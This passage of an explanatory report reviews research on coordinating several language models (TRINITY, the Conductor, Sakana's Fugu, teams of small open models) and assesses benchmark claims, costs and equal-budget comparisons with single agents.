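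The head is hard to train despite its size. The only feedback is whether the final answer was right, and each parameter has very little effect on that. Labelling the best choice at every turn would cost too much, because five turns with 21 combinations of model and role allow about four million sequences per question. Xu and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES, which repeats four steps:

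1. The software makes about 32 slightly different copies of the current parameters.
2. It tests each copy in 16 runs and records how often the final answer is right.
3. It averages the best copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and starts the next round from the result.
4. It adjusts how much each parameter will vary in the next round.

A round takes about 500 runs, and training took between 1,500 and 40,000 runs in all. The trained coordinator averaged 70.3% over four tests, compared with 66.1% for supervised training, 60.3% for random search and 37.0% for REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. These results are evidence about training a tiny head. They don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general, since GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, worked for ToolOrchestra.

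Those four tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU, RLPR (general reasoning) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). TRINITY had trained on other questions of the same kinds. Each reply was at most 4,096 tokens long, with the models' reasoning set to the minimum. The average fell by 4.5 points when the coordinator chose roles but sent every call to GPT-5, and by 3.4 points when it chose models but not roles.

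The gains were smaller on unfamiliar tests. Xu and colleagues tried TRINITY on AIME (a 30-question mathematics competition), BigCodeBench (practical coding) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). It averaged 54.2% across the three, compared with 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. TRINITY tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench and led by one question on AIME and three on GPQA Diamond.

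TRINITY's best-known result is 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a record at the time, with the limit on reply length removed. GPT-5 scored 83.8%, or about four fewer problems out of 175. The trained coordinator used only the three commercial models on this test. With at most two turns, TRINITY scored 82.3%, lower than GPT-5 alone, so its lead depended on additional turns.

The small coordinator may choose well mostly by recognising the type of question and picking the model that does best on that type, much as a nearest-neighbour router does. A simple classifier could tell from the coordinator's hidden states, without errors, which of the four training tests a question came from.

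### The Conductor: writing the whole plan

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) used the same pool but had the coordinator write the instructions too. The Conductor is a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Before any other model starts, it writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists: the subtasks, the model for each subtask, and the earlier results that each model may see. The output of the last step is the answer.

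In one published example, tickets to a show cost $20 each. Susan buys four with a 25% discount, Pam buys five with a 30% discount, and the question is how much more Pam pays. The Conductor wrote this plan:

| Step | Model | Subtask | Earlier results it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Work out what Susan's tickets cost | None |
| 2 | Model 2 | Work out what Pam's tickets cost | None |
| 3 | Model 3 | Find the difference | All |

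The first two steps should give $60 and $70, and the third $10. Neither of the first two models receives the other's output, so a mistake by one can't affect the other's answer. For a harder programming problem about travel between cities, the Conductor assigned the strategy to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the code to GPT-5. Sometimes it assigns Gemini its own job of devising the subtasks and directing the other models.

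The Conductor writes every instruction before any model starts work, so it can't adjust the plan to what the models find. In the supplier invoice check, it couldn't add a step when a model read the contracts and found the amendment. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a recursive version, which reads the final answer and either accepts it or writes a new plan. With replies limited to 4,096 tokens, this raised the average score on AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA from 61.9% to 63.0%.

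The researchers trained the Conductor with GRPO for 200 iterations on 960 problems, drawn from the same four sources as TRINITY's. In each iteration, it wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, and the other models carried them out. A plan scored 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the software couldn't read its lists. The prompt identified the models only by number, so the Conductor had to learn from the results what each was good at.

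Training the Conductor took only two H100 processors, but it also required running 51,200 plans. At the finished Conductor's average of 2.4 cents per question, those runs would cost about $1,200. A small company could afford this if it had access to the frontier models.

### Why the Conductor's lead varies

Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor in two settings. In the unconstrained setting, every model could write and reason as much as its provider allowed, and the comparison used each single model's best score from any source, including public leaderboards. In the constrained setting, each call was limited to 4,096 tokens and minimal reasoning.

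| Setting | Tests | Conductor | Best single model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All seven | 77.27 | 74.78 (GPT-5) | 2.5 |
| Unconstrained | AIME, BigCodeBench, GPQA | 72.89 | 68.62 (GPT-5) | 4.3 |
| Constrained | AIME, BigCodeBench, GPQA | 61.93 | 52.34 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.6 |

The choice of tests explains a small part of the difference. The average over seven tests includes MATH500 and MMLU, on which GPT-5 scored 99.0% and 93.5%, leaving little room for improvement. On the three tests that appear in both settings, the lead was still more than twice as large with the limits as without them.

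The limits hurt a single model more than a team. A model working alone had to solve each AIME problem in one short reply, whereas the Conductor could spread the work over five. The Conductor scored 66.7% on AIME, while Gemini and GPT-5 each scored 46.7%. This 20-point lead accounts for about 70% of the Conductor's total lead on the three tests. When GPT-5 could reason at length, it scored 90.8% by itself, and the Conductor scored 93.3%.

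Nielsen and colleagues partly checked this on the four tests related to the training data. The Conductor averaged 72.4% on them, 8.2 points more than Gemini scored with one short reply. Letting Gemini write five times as much reduced the lead to 4.8 points. But Gemini's reasoning was still set to the minimum, so that score was not the best it could do alone.

The unconstrained result is a better guide for someone who can already use these models normally. Even the 2.5-point lead overstates what the plans add. Using Gemini for GPQA and BigCodeBench and GPT-5 for the other five tests would have averaged 75.8%, only about 1.5 points below the Conductor. TRINITY also scored higher than the Conductor on LiveCodeBench (86.2% versus 83.9%), so writing instructions did not always beat choosing from standard roles.

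On MMLU, the Conductor cost an average of 0.9 cents per question, about three times as much as asking GPT-5 once (about 0.28 cents, based on 1.38 cents for five separate answers). It raised accuracy from 89.8% to 93.1%. Nielsen and colleagues say that only one of the rival multi-model systems was cheaper, but two were cheaper by their own cost figures. In those figures, MasRouter cost 1.3 cents per question and the Conductor 2.4, although MasRouter used more tokens.

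### What the trained coordinator adds

To separate the effect of the plans from that of the pool, Nielsen and colleagues had GPT-5 carry out every step. In the unconstrained setting, this averaged 69.8% on AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA, against 68.6% for GPT-5 alone and 72.9% for the Conductor with its full pool. Most of the gain on these tests therefore came from using several models. The instructions mattered more for programming: when every model received the same request to solve the question, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3% to 58.6% in the constrained setting, while the other three scores fell by less than a point.

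The researchers also replaced the Conductor with frontier models that had not been trained to coordinate, and had them write plans for the three commercial models. On AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72.0% as the coordinator and GPT-5 70.9%, close to the Conductor's 72.9%. The Conductor led by more on LiveCodeBench, with 83.9% to Gemini's 70.3%, but the Conductor had trained on earlier problems from that benchmark. So on unfamiliar tests, training let a 7-billion-parameter model plan about as well as a frontier model.

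GPT-5 did much worse when it could choose from all seven models, averaging 63.0% on the three tests. It often gave weak models important jobs, such as the final check. Nielsen and colleagues blame its mistaken beliefs about the models' abilities, but they also say its prompt was identical to the Conductor's. If so, GPT-5 saw the models only as numbers and had no way to know which were weak, whereas the Conductor had learned this in training.

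A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same models as the 7-billion-parameter version, mostly the three commercial ones. Both beat the rival systems on LiveCodeBench, but the larger Conductor did better because it wrote better instructions. Choosing a good model evidently takes less ability than explaining to it what to do. In one mathematics problem, for example, the user wanted only the final result. The smaller Conductor passed this instruction on to the first model, so the second had no working to check.

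### A pool without commercial models

The original Conductor rarely used open-weight models. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained it further, giving it a random subset of the model pool for each question so that it would learn to work with whichever models were available. Using only open-weight models, this version beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% in the constrained setting.

This is one of the better results for teams without a frontier model. In the constrained setting, the best open-weight model in the pool averaged 56.4% on the four familiar tests and Claude averaged 61.0%, so the team had to beat its best member by more than 4.6 points to overtake Claude.

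But these conditions favoured the team. Claude was limited to one short reply without extended reasoning, and it was weaker than GPT-5 and Gemini under these limits. Without them, Claude averaged 65.7% over all seven tests, while the best open-weight model averaged 56.6%. The researchers reported the open-only team's result only with the limits in place, so it doesn't show that the team can beat Claude without them.

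The models that the Conductor directed were also not small, with 27 to 32 billion parameters each. A company with a workstation could still run them without relying on a frontier developer.

### Fugu: from one question to a long task

Sakana AI turned this research into two products, which it markets partly as protection against export controls. Fugu builds on TRINITY and picks one model at a time, so it is nearly as fast as calling that model directly. Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and takes longer because it coordinates several models. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) does not give the size of either coordinator, so it is unclear whether they count as small.

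Fugu has a selection head like TRINITY's, but it chooses a model without assigning a role. The head reads a hidden state from near the start of the coordinator's output, so the coordinator doesn't have to write an answer before handing over the request.

Training begins with single questions that have known answers. Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on each question and averaged its results. It then turned the averages into a target for the head. If model *j* has an average score of *r*ⱼ, its share of the target is

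exp(*r*ⱼ/*τ*) / (exp(*r*₁/*τ*) + exp(*r*₂/*τ*) + … + exp(*r*ₖ/*τ*))

where *k* is the number of models and *τ* controls how strongly the target favours the best ones. Suppose three models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on a question, and *τ* is 0.2. Their shares are 61%, 37% and 2%. Training adjusts the head so that its own probabilities come close to these.

A target of this kind is called soft because it divides the weight among the models. A hard label would give all the weight to the first model and treat the second, which is nearly as good, as no better than the third. Soft targets also keep the head from learning too much from small differences that may be due to chance.

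Single questions don't show how a model behaves over a long task. Some models make good plans but are unreliable when they edit files or respond to errors, and others are the reverse. In its second stage of training, Fugu therefore worked on multi-turn tasks based on records from coding software such as Claude Code and Codex. It chose a model at every turn and was rewarded only for completing the whole task. Sakana AI improved the head with TRINITY's evolutionary method, which was more stable here than further supervised training.

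Fugu can therefore change models partway through a task. In one test, GPT-5.5 set up some files and tried to merge two versions of a program. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved the conflict and worked out the solution.

Like the Conductor, Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps and was trained with GRPO and the same rewards. Its pool includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Unlike the Conductor's models, these can use tools. Sakana AI found that if later models saw everything the first had done, they tended to take the same approach and added little. Within a plan, each model therefore sees only its own tool calls and the results the plan allows it to see. When the user sends another request, the models can see the tool calls from earlier plans, so they don't have to find the same files again.

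One example shows the value of a second model. GPT-5.5 built a server for distributing software and checked that it could be reached. Fugu-Ultra then assigned Opus 4.8 to look for risks. Opus found that the check had succeeded only because an old server process was still running, and GPT-5.5 used this finding to finish the job. A verifier that read only GPT-5.5's report would probably have accepted the work.

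### How Fugu compares with the models it uses

The next table compares the June versions of Fugu with the best of the three named models on each test. Scores are in percent. The last column gives the source of each single model's score. Some of these scores come from the testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single model | Source of single-model scores |
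|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | Providers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | Providers or public leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Vals AI |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | Sakana AI |
| HLE | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | Providers or Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | Providers; Sakana AI for Opus |
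| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Providers |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) | Public leaderboard |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | Providers |

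Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. It averaged 74.4%, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5, the best single model overall. Picking the best model for each test would have averaged 72.8%, about 1.5 points less than Fugu-Ultra. The Conductor made a similar gain with older models. Fugu-Ultra's clearest gains were in programming, and it gained almost nothing on HLE.

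Fugu averaged 71.9%, higher than any single model but lower than the 72.8% from picking the best model for each test. It trailed the best model most on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 scored ten points higher. Differences in the software around the models may explain some of that gap, but a simple rule to send software bugs to Opus would probably have worked better.

Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, says that the model providers reported every score except Fugu's own. But according to the technical report's appendix, providers reported all the single-model scores for only three of the eleven tests.

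Small differences are unreliable because the scores come from different sources. On SciCode, for example, Sakana AI found that outdated software packages could make correct answers fail, and updated them before testing Fugu. The single models' scores came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so Fugu may have had an advantage. LiveCodeBench Pro gives the fairest comparison, because Sakana AI ran all the models itself. Fugu-Ultra led there by 2.4 points, and Fugu scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5.

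Sakana AI also compared the systems on longer projects, using the same settings for every model. In one, agents spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. With Fugu-Ultra, the small model's error averaged 0.9774 over three runs, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead in writing a program to find the reading order of scattered text in classical Japanese letters. It scored 0.776 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best single model, although the test had only 25 pages.

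In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reported that Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests. On one of these, Chartography, which tests the interpretation of charts, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Another of the five was Sakana AI's internal coding test. The comparison also predates Fable 5.2.

The pool for Fugu Ultra v2 did not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so a team can apparently outperform a stronger model that it can't call. Sakana AI also says that the system does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models, but the announcement does not list the whole pool, which could include frontier models other than those three. Fugu Max, the cheaper version, uses more open-weight models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron family. It costs $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written,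 a quarter or less of Fable 5.2's prices. Customers reach both versions through Sakana AI's service, so they depend on Sakana AI and the suppliers it chooses instead of on one frontier developer.

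## Teams built only from small open models

ToolOrchestra, the Conductor and Fugu owe most of their scores to the frontier models they call. A team of only small models that worked as well would be far more useful to people without access to frontier models. Papers on such teams often report that the team matched a large model, but that model is sometimes a bigger one from the same family and sometimes a frontier model that is a year or two old. Few researchers compare their team with the best general agents of the same date. These teams can match bigger models from the same family and, on some tests, older frontier models, but that doesn't show they can match the best agents available today.

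### An 8B team and a 32B agent

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, ran the best-controlled of these tests. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, without extra training. An orchestrator analyses the question, writes a plan and hands subtasks to three workers. One searches the web, another writes and runs Python code, and the third opens text files, spreadsheets and PDFs. The workers are general models, so only their instructions and tools make them specialists. The workers don't exchange messages with each other.

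The orchestrator and the workers write to a shared memory, which holds the analysis of the question, the steps taken so far, the results from tools and the intermediate goals. Only the orchestrator reads it. At each turn, the software builds a short prompt from this memory instead of repeating the whole record, so the prompts grow slowly.

For comparison, a single Qwen3 model used the same tools directly and reread its full record at every turn. The researchers could also switch "thinking" on or off for each model, which controls whether it writes out its reasoning before it acts or answers. The table gives scores in percent, with thinking on for the orchestrator and the single models. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents.

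| System | GAIA (165 questions) | AIME (60) | GPQA Diamond (198) | MuSiQue (200) | HLE (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B alone, no tools | 8.5 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8B alone, with tools | 21.8 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 32B alone, with tools | 23.0 | 45.0 | 60.1 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

On GAIA, the 8B team and the single 32B agent each answered 38 of the 165 questions correctly. On AIME, the team solved 33 of 60 problems and the 32B agent solved 27. The 32B agent led by only two to five questions on each of the other three tests. A team can therefore roughly match a model four times the size of its members, at least within one model family.

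Żywot and colleagues show only that HLE is beyond Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They suggest that it is beyond current systems of any design, but GPT-5 with search and code had already answered more than a third of the text-only questions correctly.

The single 8B agent with tools is a more revealing comparison because it shows what dividing the work adds. It answered 36 GAIA questions correctly, two fewer than the team, and chance alone could easily produce a bigger gap. With neither tools nor thinking, the 8B model answered eight. Tools and thinking together therefore added 28 correct answers, while the team structure added two. With thinking off, the team answered 21 correctly and the single agent 25. The 8B team did best, with 41, when the workers could think as well.

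The workers did not contribute to the team's win on AIME, because the orchestrator made no tool calls there with thinking on. The gain came from the shared memory. When the researchers removed it, the AIME score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, exactly what the 8B model scored alone without tools. The GPQA score fell from 58.6% to 50.5%, also close to the model's score alone. The model probably does better when it writes an analysis of the problem and then starts again with that analysis in its context, which a single agent could also do.

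The team was much faster, though. On two H100 processors, it took 8.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 24.8 for the single 8B agent and 34.3 for the 32B agent.

### Planning matters more than the workers

Żywot and colleagues also varied the size of the workers. Under an 8B orchestrator with thinking on, workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters gave GAIA scores of 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6%. Making the workers 19 times larger let the team answer one more question correctly. With thinking off, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, so larger workers partly made up for a poor plan. The researchers conclude that planning limits these teams more than carrying out the plan does.

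One GAIA question, which asks what a character says in a particular online video, shows why. With thinking turned off, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. Better workers could not have prevented this failure. With thinking turned on, the orchestrator noticed that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Thinking sometimes hurt too, as when the orchestrator decided that a document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

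Whether the orchestrator reasoned before acting mattered more than its size. When all models had thinking turned on and the workers were 8B models, a 32B orchestrator scored 21.2% on GAIA and an 8B orchestrator scored 24.8%. The difference is only six questions, but it doesn't suggest that a larger orchestrator from the same family would help much.

These results support NVIDIA's claim that very small models can do the routine work in an agent, but they are evidence against the idea that a team's competence comes mostly from its specialists. Removing the web searcher cut the team's GAIA score to 13.3%, and removing the file inspector cut it to 16.4%, so the score depended far more on the tools than on the capability of the models operating them.

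Training can make a small model good at a narrow job. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a trained Qwen3-8B chose exactly the right set of tools for 41.5% of requests, compared with 30.6% for the best set-up of a 402-billion-parameter model without that training. Żywot and colleagues did not test trained specialists like this one. But if a 32B worker adds one correct answer across 165 questions, a specialist that searches or writes code slightly better probably won't add many either.

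The finding may apply only when the workers know little that the orchestrator doesn't. A better plan can't supply knowledge that no model in the team has. An untrained Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% on HLE when Su and colleagues let it call GPT-5 and other large models, but only 4.0% with small workers in Żywot and colleagues' test. The two studies used different question samples and software, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the stronger models. The trained orchestrator in *E³-ORCH* more than doubled its GAIA score when GPT-5-mini replaced its 7B workers.

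Workers also matter more when the steps themselves are hard to carry out. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams that operate websites from screenshots. A planner sets the next goal, an actor clicks and types, and a memory manager retrieves notes from earlier successful runs. The researchers enlarged one model at a time and fitted a line relating success to model size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. The planner again mattered most, but the actor, which has to find the right button on a crowded page, also clearly benefited from being larger.

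### Specialists made from workflows

Some developers specialise the software around a model instead of the model. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, tested this approach at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Many companies draw their business processes as flowcharts in a standard notation called BPMN. The bank's system uses a fixed procedure to turn such a flowchart into an agent. It splits the chart into steps, writes and tests the code for each one, and assembles the agent from a template. At each stage, the model receives only the information it needs.

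Borman and colleagues compared this system with Roo and Cline, two general coding agents that used the same language model. Each system built 100 working agents for ten processes, such as filling an online order or registering a player for a tournament. The specialist system's agents called exactly the right tools in the right order in 57.7% of test runs, compared with 48.6% for Cline's and 38.1% for Roo's. Building an agent took the specialist system about 55,000 tokens, while the other two needed more than a million.

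This is good evidence for specialised workflows, but it does not show that small models can replace large ones, because every system used the same model. Borman and colleagues also devised the ten processes themselves and gave each one fixed rules, so a person had already done the planning. They acknowledge that ordinary software could follow such a chart directly. Even with the chart, the best agents made at least one mistake in 42% of runs.

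### Ten small models against GPT-4.1

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) claimed in *The Avengers* that ten open models of about 7 billion parameters could together beat OpenAI's leading models. Their system sorts questions into 64 groups of similar questions and, like the later router Avengers-Pro, picks the model that did best on questions similar to the new one. That model answers ten times, and the system returns the most common answer.

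The system averaged 70.5% across 15 tests of mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, averaged 69.2%, and the older GPT-4o averaged 60.2%.

About nine tenths of the team's lead over GPT-4.1 comes from one test, MBPP, which consists of short Python problems. GPT-4.1 scored 57.7% on it, 25 points lower than GPT-4o, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers more than with its programming. If GPT-4.1 had matched GPT-4o on MBPP, it would have averaged 70.9% and finished ahead of the team.

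Voting also raised the team's average on the tests other than code from 59.2% to 67.0%. Zhang and colleagues gave the individual small models and the rival routers ten attempts too, but they describe no voting for GPT-4.1. They also did not include o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released the same week as GPT-4.1.

The ten models complement each other. Even with voting, the best single model averaged 60.9%, almost ten points below the team. But using the best small model for each test would have averaged 69.6%, so most of the gain comes from knowing which model suits which kind of test. One model, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's large reasoning model, scored 61.7% on AIME alone, the same as the whole team.

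Some true specialists did contribute. The system sent about 40% of medical exam questions to a medical model that a small group of university students had developed. The team of models scored 73.9% on that exam, above the general Qwen model's 65.3% but below GPT-4.1's 88.8%. The system also used some specialists outside their fields, sending about half the questions in a school science test to a model trained for finance.

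Closer collaboration between the small models did not help. When the system combined several answers into one instead of voting, it averaged 56.7% on tests other than code, below the 59.2% from a single answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods to small models' short memories and difficulty following instructions. This is a bad sign for teams that rely on one small model to judge and combine the work of others.

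The Avengers therefore came close to one leading model of the time on single questions, even though its models fit on a laptop. The Conductor's pool of open models, which had up to 32 billion parameters each, beat Claude Sonnet 4 when every model had to answer briefly. Neither test required an agent to carry out a long task.

### Web, desktop and software tasks

Wu and colleagues have the best results for small-only teams on long tasks. In their tests on four websites from the WebVoyager benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 12.3% of tasks alone, while a team with copies of that model in all three roles completed 44.7%. They report that the team outperformed both GPT-4o (20.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.0%), each working alone.

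But the larger models also improved when they worked as teams. With the same three roles, GPT-4o completed 47.3% of the tasks and Gemini 43.6%, so the small team roughly matched these two older frontier models under equal conditions. The memory manager also drew on successful runs from the same four websites, which the models working alone did not have. Wu and colleagues note that complete commercial agents such as OpenAI's Operator score substantially higher.

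Dividing the work helped more in Wu and colleagues' tests than in Żywot and colleagues'. A single 7B model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 26.1% over nine groups of web tasks. A 7B team in which only the planner received the same training averaged 35.1%, close to the 36.6% Claude 4 averaged alone. The training data were the same, but the team makes three model calls at every step. Training the planner may help newer small models less. It added 7.7 points to the 7B team's score, but only 0.6 to the score of a team built from the later Qwen3-VL-8B.

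The same method was much less successful at operating a desktop computer. On OSWorld, which tests work in ordinary programs, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 18.1% of tasks alone and 22.1% as a team. On documents, spreadsheets and presentations, the team did slightly worse than the single model (13.0% compared with 14.6%). The older 7B team completed only 3.1% of tasks that involve several programs, which are the tasks most like checking invoices against contracts and writing a report.

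The small team formatted its commands correctly. On MCPBench, a test of tools that software can call directly, splitting the work between a planner and an actor raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of successful calls from 70% to 100%. The desktop results show that a team can issue valid commands and still fail most of its tasks.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) helps to show where small models begin to struggle by testing 16 open models, each working alone, against GPT-5 on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. Gemma4 26B, the best open model overall, passed 60.0% of runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Gemma's lead depends on a task that required a summary, which GPT-5 failed nine times because its technical terms differed from those the checker expected. Passing those runs would have put GPT-5 about three points ahead.

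GPT-5 and Gemma both nearly always succeeded when one tool call was enough. On the hardest tasks, which require a plan that respects several constraints, GPT-5 succeeded in five of 49 runs and Gemma in none. One 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 16%, so these results aren't clear evidence that only frontier models can plan. Neither GPT-5 nor any of the open models was reliable on these tasks, even though they allow at most ten steps. Every model the researchers tested did worse when simply told to break the task into parts.

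Real software work can take hundreds of steps, and small errors compound along the way. According to *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), repeating the failed work or handing it to a person then uses up some of the savings. *SWEnergy* (2025) tested small models in systems built to repair programs. In one of these systems, AutoCodeRover, Google's Gemma fixed nothing in any of the repeated runs. The study attributes the failure to the systems being designed on the assumption that a highly capable model would do the reasoning.

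Larger open models had a similar problem in 2025. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained for software repair often got stuck repeating the same action, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely did. Of the 32-billion-parameter model's failures, 53% involved running into a limit. Simple changes to the surrounding software could interrupt the repetition, but they did not seem to help the model solve more problems.

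The gap remains large with newer models. Delegent's two helper models solved few or none of the long engineering tasks when they worked alone, while the frontier model solved more than half. A well-designed team of small models might do better, but even Sharma and Mehta, who favour small models, would use a large one for complex repairs across a big code base.

### How far behind the frontier

GAIA shows most clearly how far small teams trail frontier agents, because researchers have tested both on it. Żywot and colleagues' team of small models answered 38 of the 165 public validation questions (23%). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had already reported 106 correct answers (64%) on the same questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model about a year older than the team's results. By 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was answering 80% in AOrchestra. The small team beat the 15% that GPT-4 with plugins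 scored in 2023, but its score is much closer to GPT-4's than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Other small-only systems reach about the same level. The trained 7B team in *E³-ORCH* scored 20.5%. Srivastava and colleagues report 21.9% for a 7B Qwen model in their EFFGEN software, up from 12.5% for the model alone. But all their GAIA scores are multiples of 1/32, so they probably used only 32 questions. If so, the number of correct answers rose from four to seven.

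EFFGEN did much better on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts. The same 7B model scored 76%, compared with 14% when it had a search tool but no other help from the software. Better instructions and search queries can evidently make a small model good at looking things up. GAIA is harder because the agent must work out which facts it needs and how to use them.

Single small models have also come close to recent frontier models on some tests, as Qwen3.5 4B did on τ²-Bench. Better small models will help future teams, but they will also help single small agents, and frontier models have kept improving too. None of these studies compares a small-only team with today's best agents on work as varied as that in the Remote Labor Index, but the results on GAIA, HLE and long software tasks make it very unlikely that a current small-only team would match those agents.

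Other developers use specialists to train a single general agent instead of running them as a team. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Its developers trained separate teacher models for different fields, then distilled them into one agent. They report that it can match or beat trillion-parameter models on long tasks in science and research. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) presents a successor with added training in orchestration and verification, arguing that strong skills in individual fields are not enough for complicated tasks. Both models exceed the usual size limit for a small model.

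## Teams and single agents compared on equal budgets

A team of models can beat a single model just by using more computation. The Avengers took ten answers to each question, and Wu and colleagues' web team made three model calls at every step where a single agent made one. The extra calls may have helped more than the division of labour did. Several researchers have therefore given a single agent the same budget as a team. On equal budgets, teams built from copies of one model rarely beat the single agent, although they can win by a wide margin on work that splits into independent parts.

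### What has to be equal

Choi and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages their results over 14 combinations of model and test. A single copy scored 67.0%, a majority vote over the five initial answers scored 74.7%, and the team scored 71.5% after debating. The gain over a single copy came from having five attempts, and the debate reduced that gain.

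A developer can spend extra computation on more samples (several separate answers and a vote), on more thinking (one longer line of reasoning) or on more agents, at least one of which reads another's output. Coordination deserves credit only for a gain beyond what samples and thinking would have brought. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison might hold equal:

- thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers
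- total tokens, including everything the models read
- money
- time
- independent attempts at the task
- uses of tools and outside checks

Some researchers instead match the number of steps or model calls. The choice matters because agents working in parallel may finish sooner but use more tokens, and agents that all read a shared record may write few tokens but read many. No experiment can match everything, so researchers should choose what to match before they see the results, and report the measures they didn't match.

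Matching total tokens can require many more samples than there are agents. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before every new round, the debate uses as many tokens as

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and *r* at 0.2, *k* is 15 + 8 = 23. The fair opponent for this team is a vote over 23 answers.

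The budgets don't always have to match exactly. The single agent must have had at least as much of the chosen resource as the team for a comparison to show that coordination helped. A single agent that did equally well with no more of that resource than the team is enough to show that coordination didn't help.

### What messages can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. It rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C* and pass on. Then

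*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the invoice example, *C* includes the contract and its amendment, and *M* might be a worker's summary. The summary can leave out the amendment, but it can't contain a fact about the contract that the contract didn't.

The lowest possible error rate is also no higher for an agent that sees *C* than for one that sees only *M*, because the agent with *C* could write the message *M* itself and then decide exactly as the team would have. It may do better by using information that the message omits.

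The proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models overlook details in long texts. If *C′* is the part of the context that a model effectively uses, the inequality shows that *C′* holds no more information than *C*. It doesn't establish whether *C′* or *M* holds more, so a good summary may be more useful than a long record that the model only partly takes in.

The result also concerns information, not computation. A model can have every fact it needs and still make an arithmetic mistake, which a second attempt may fix without new information. If workers search different sources, the single agent matches them only if it has searched those sources too.

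### Equal thinking budgets in practice

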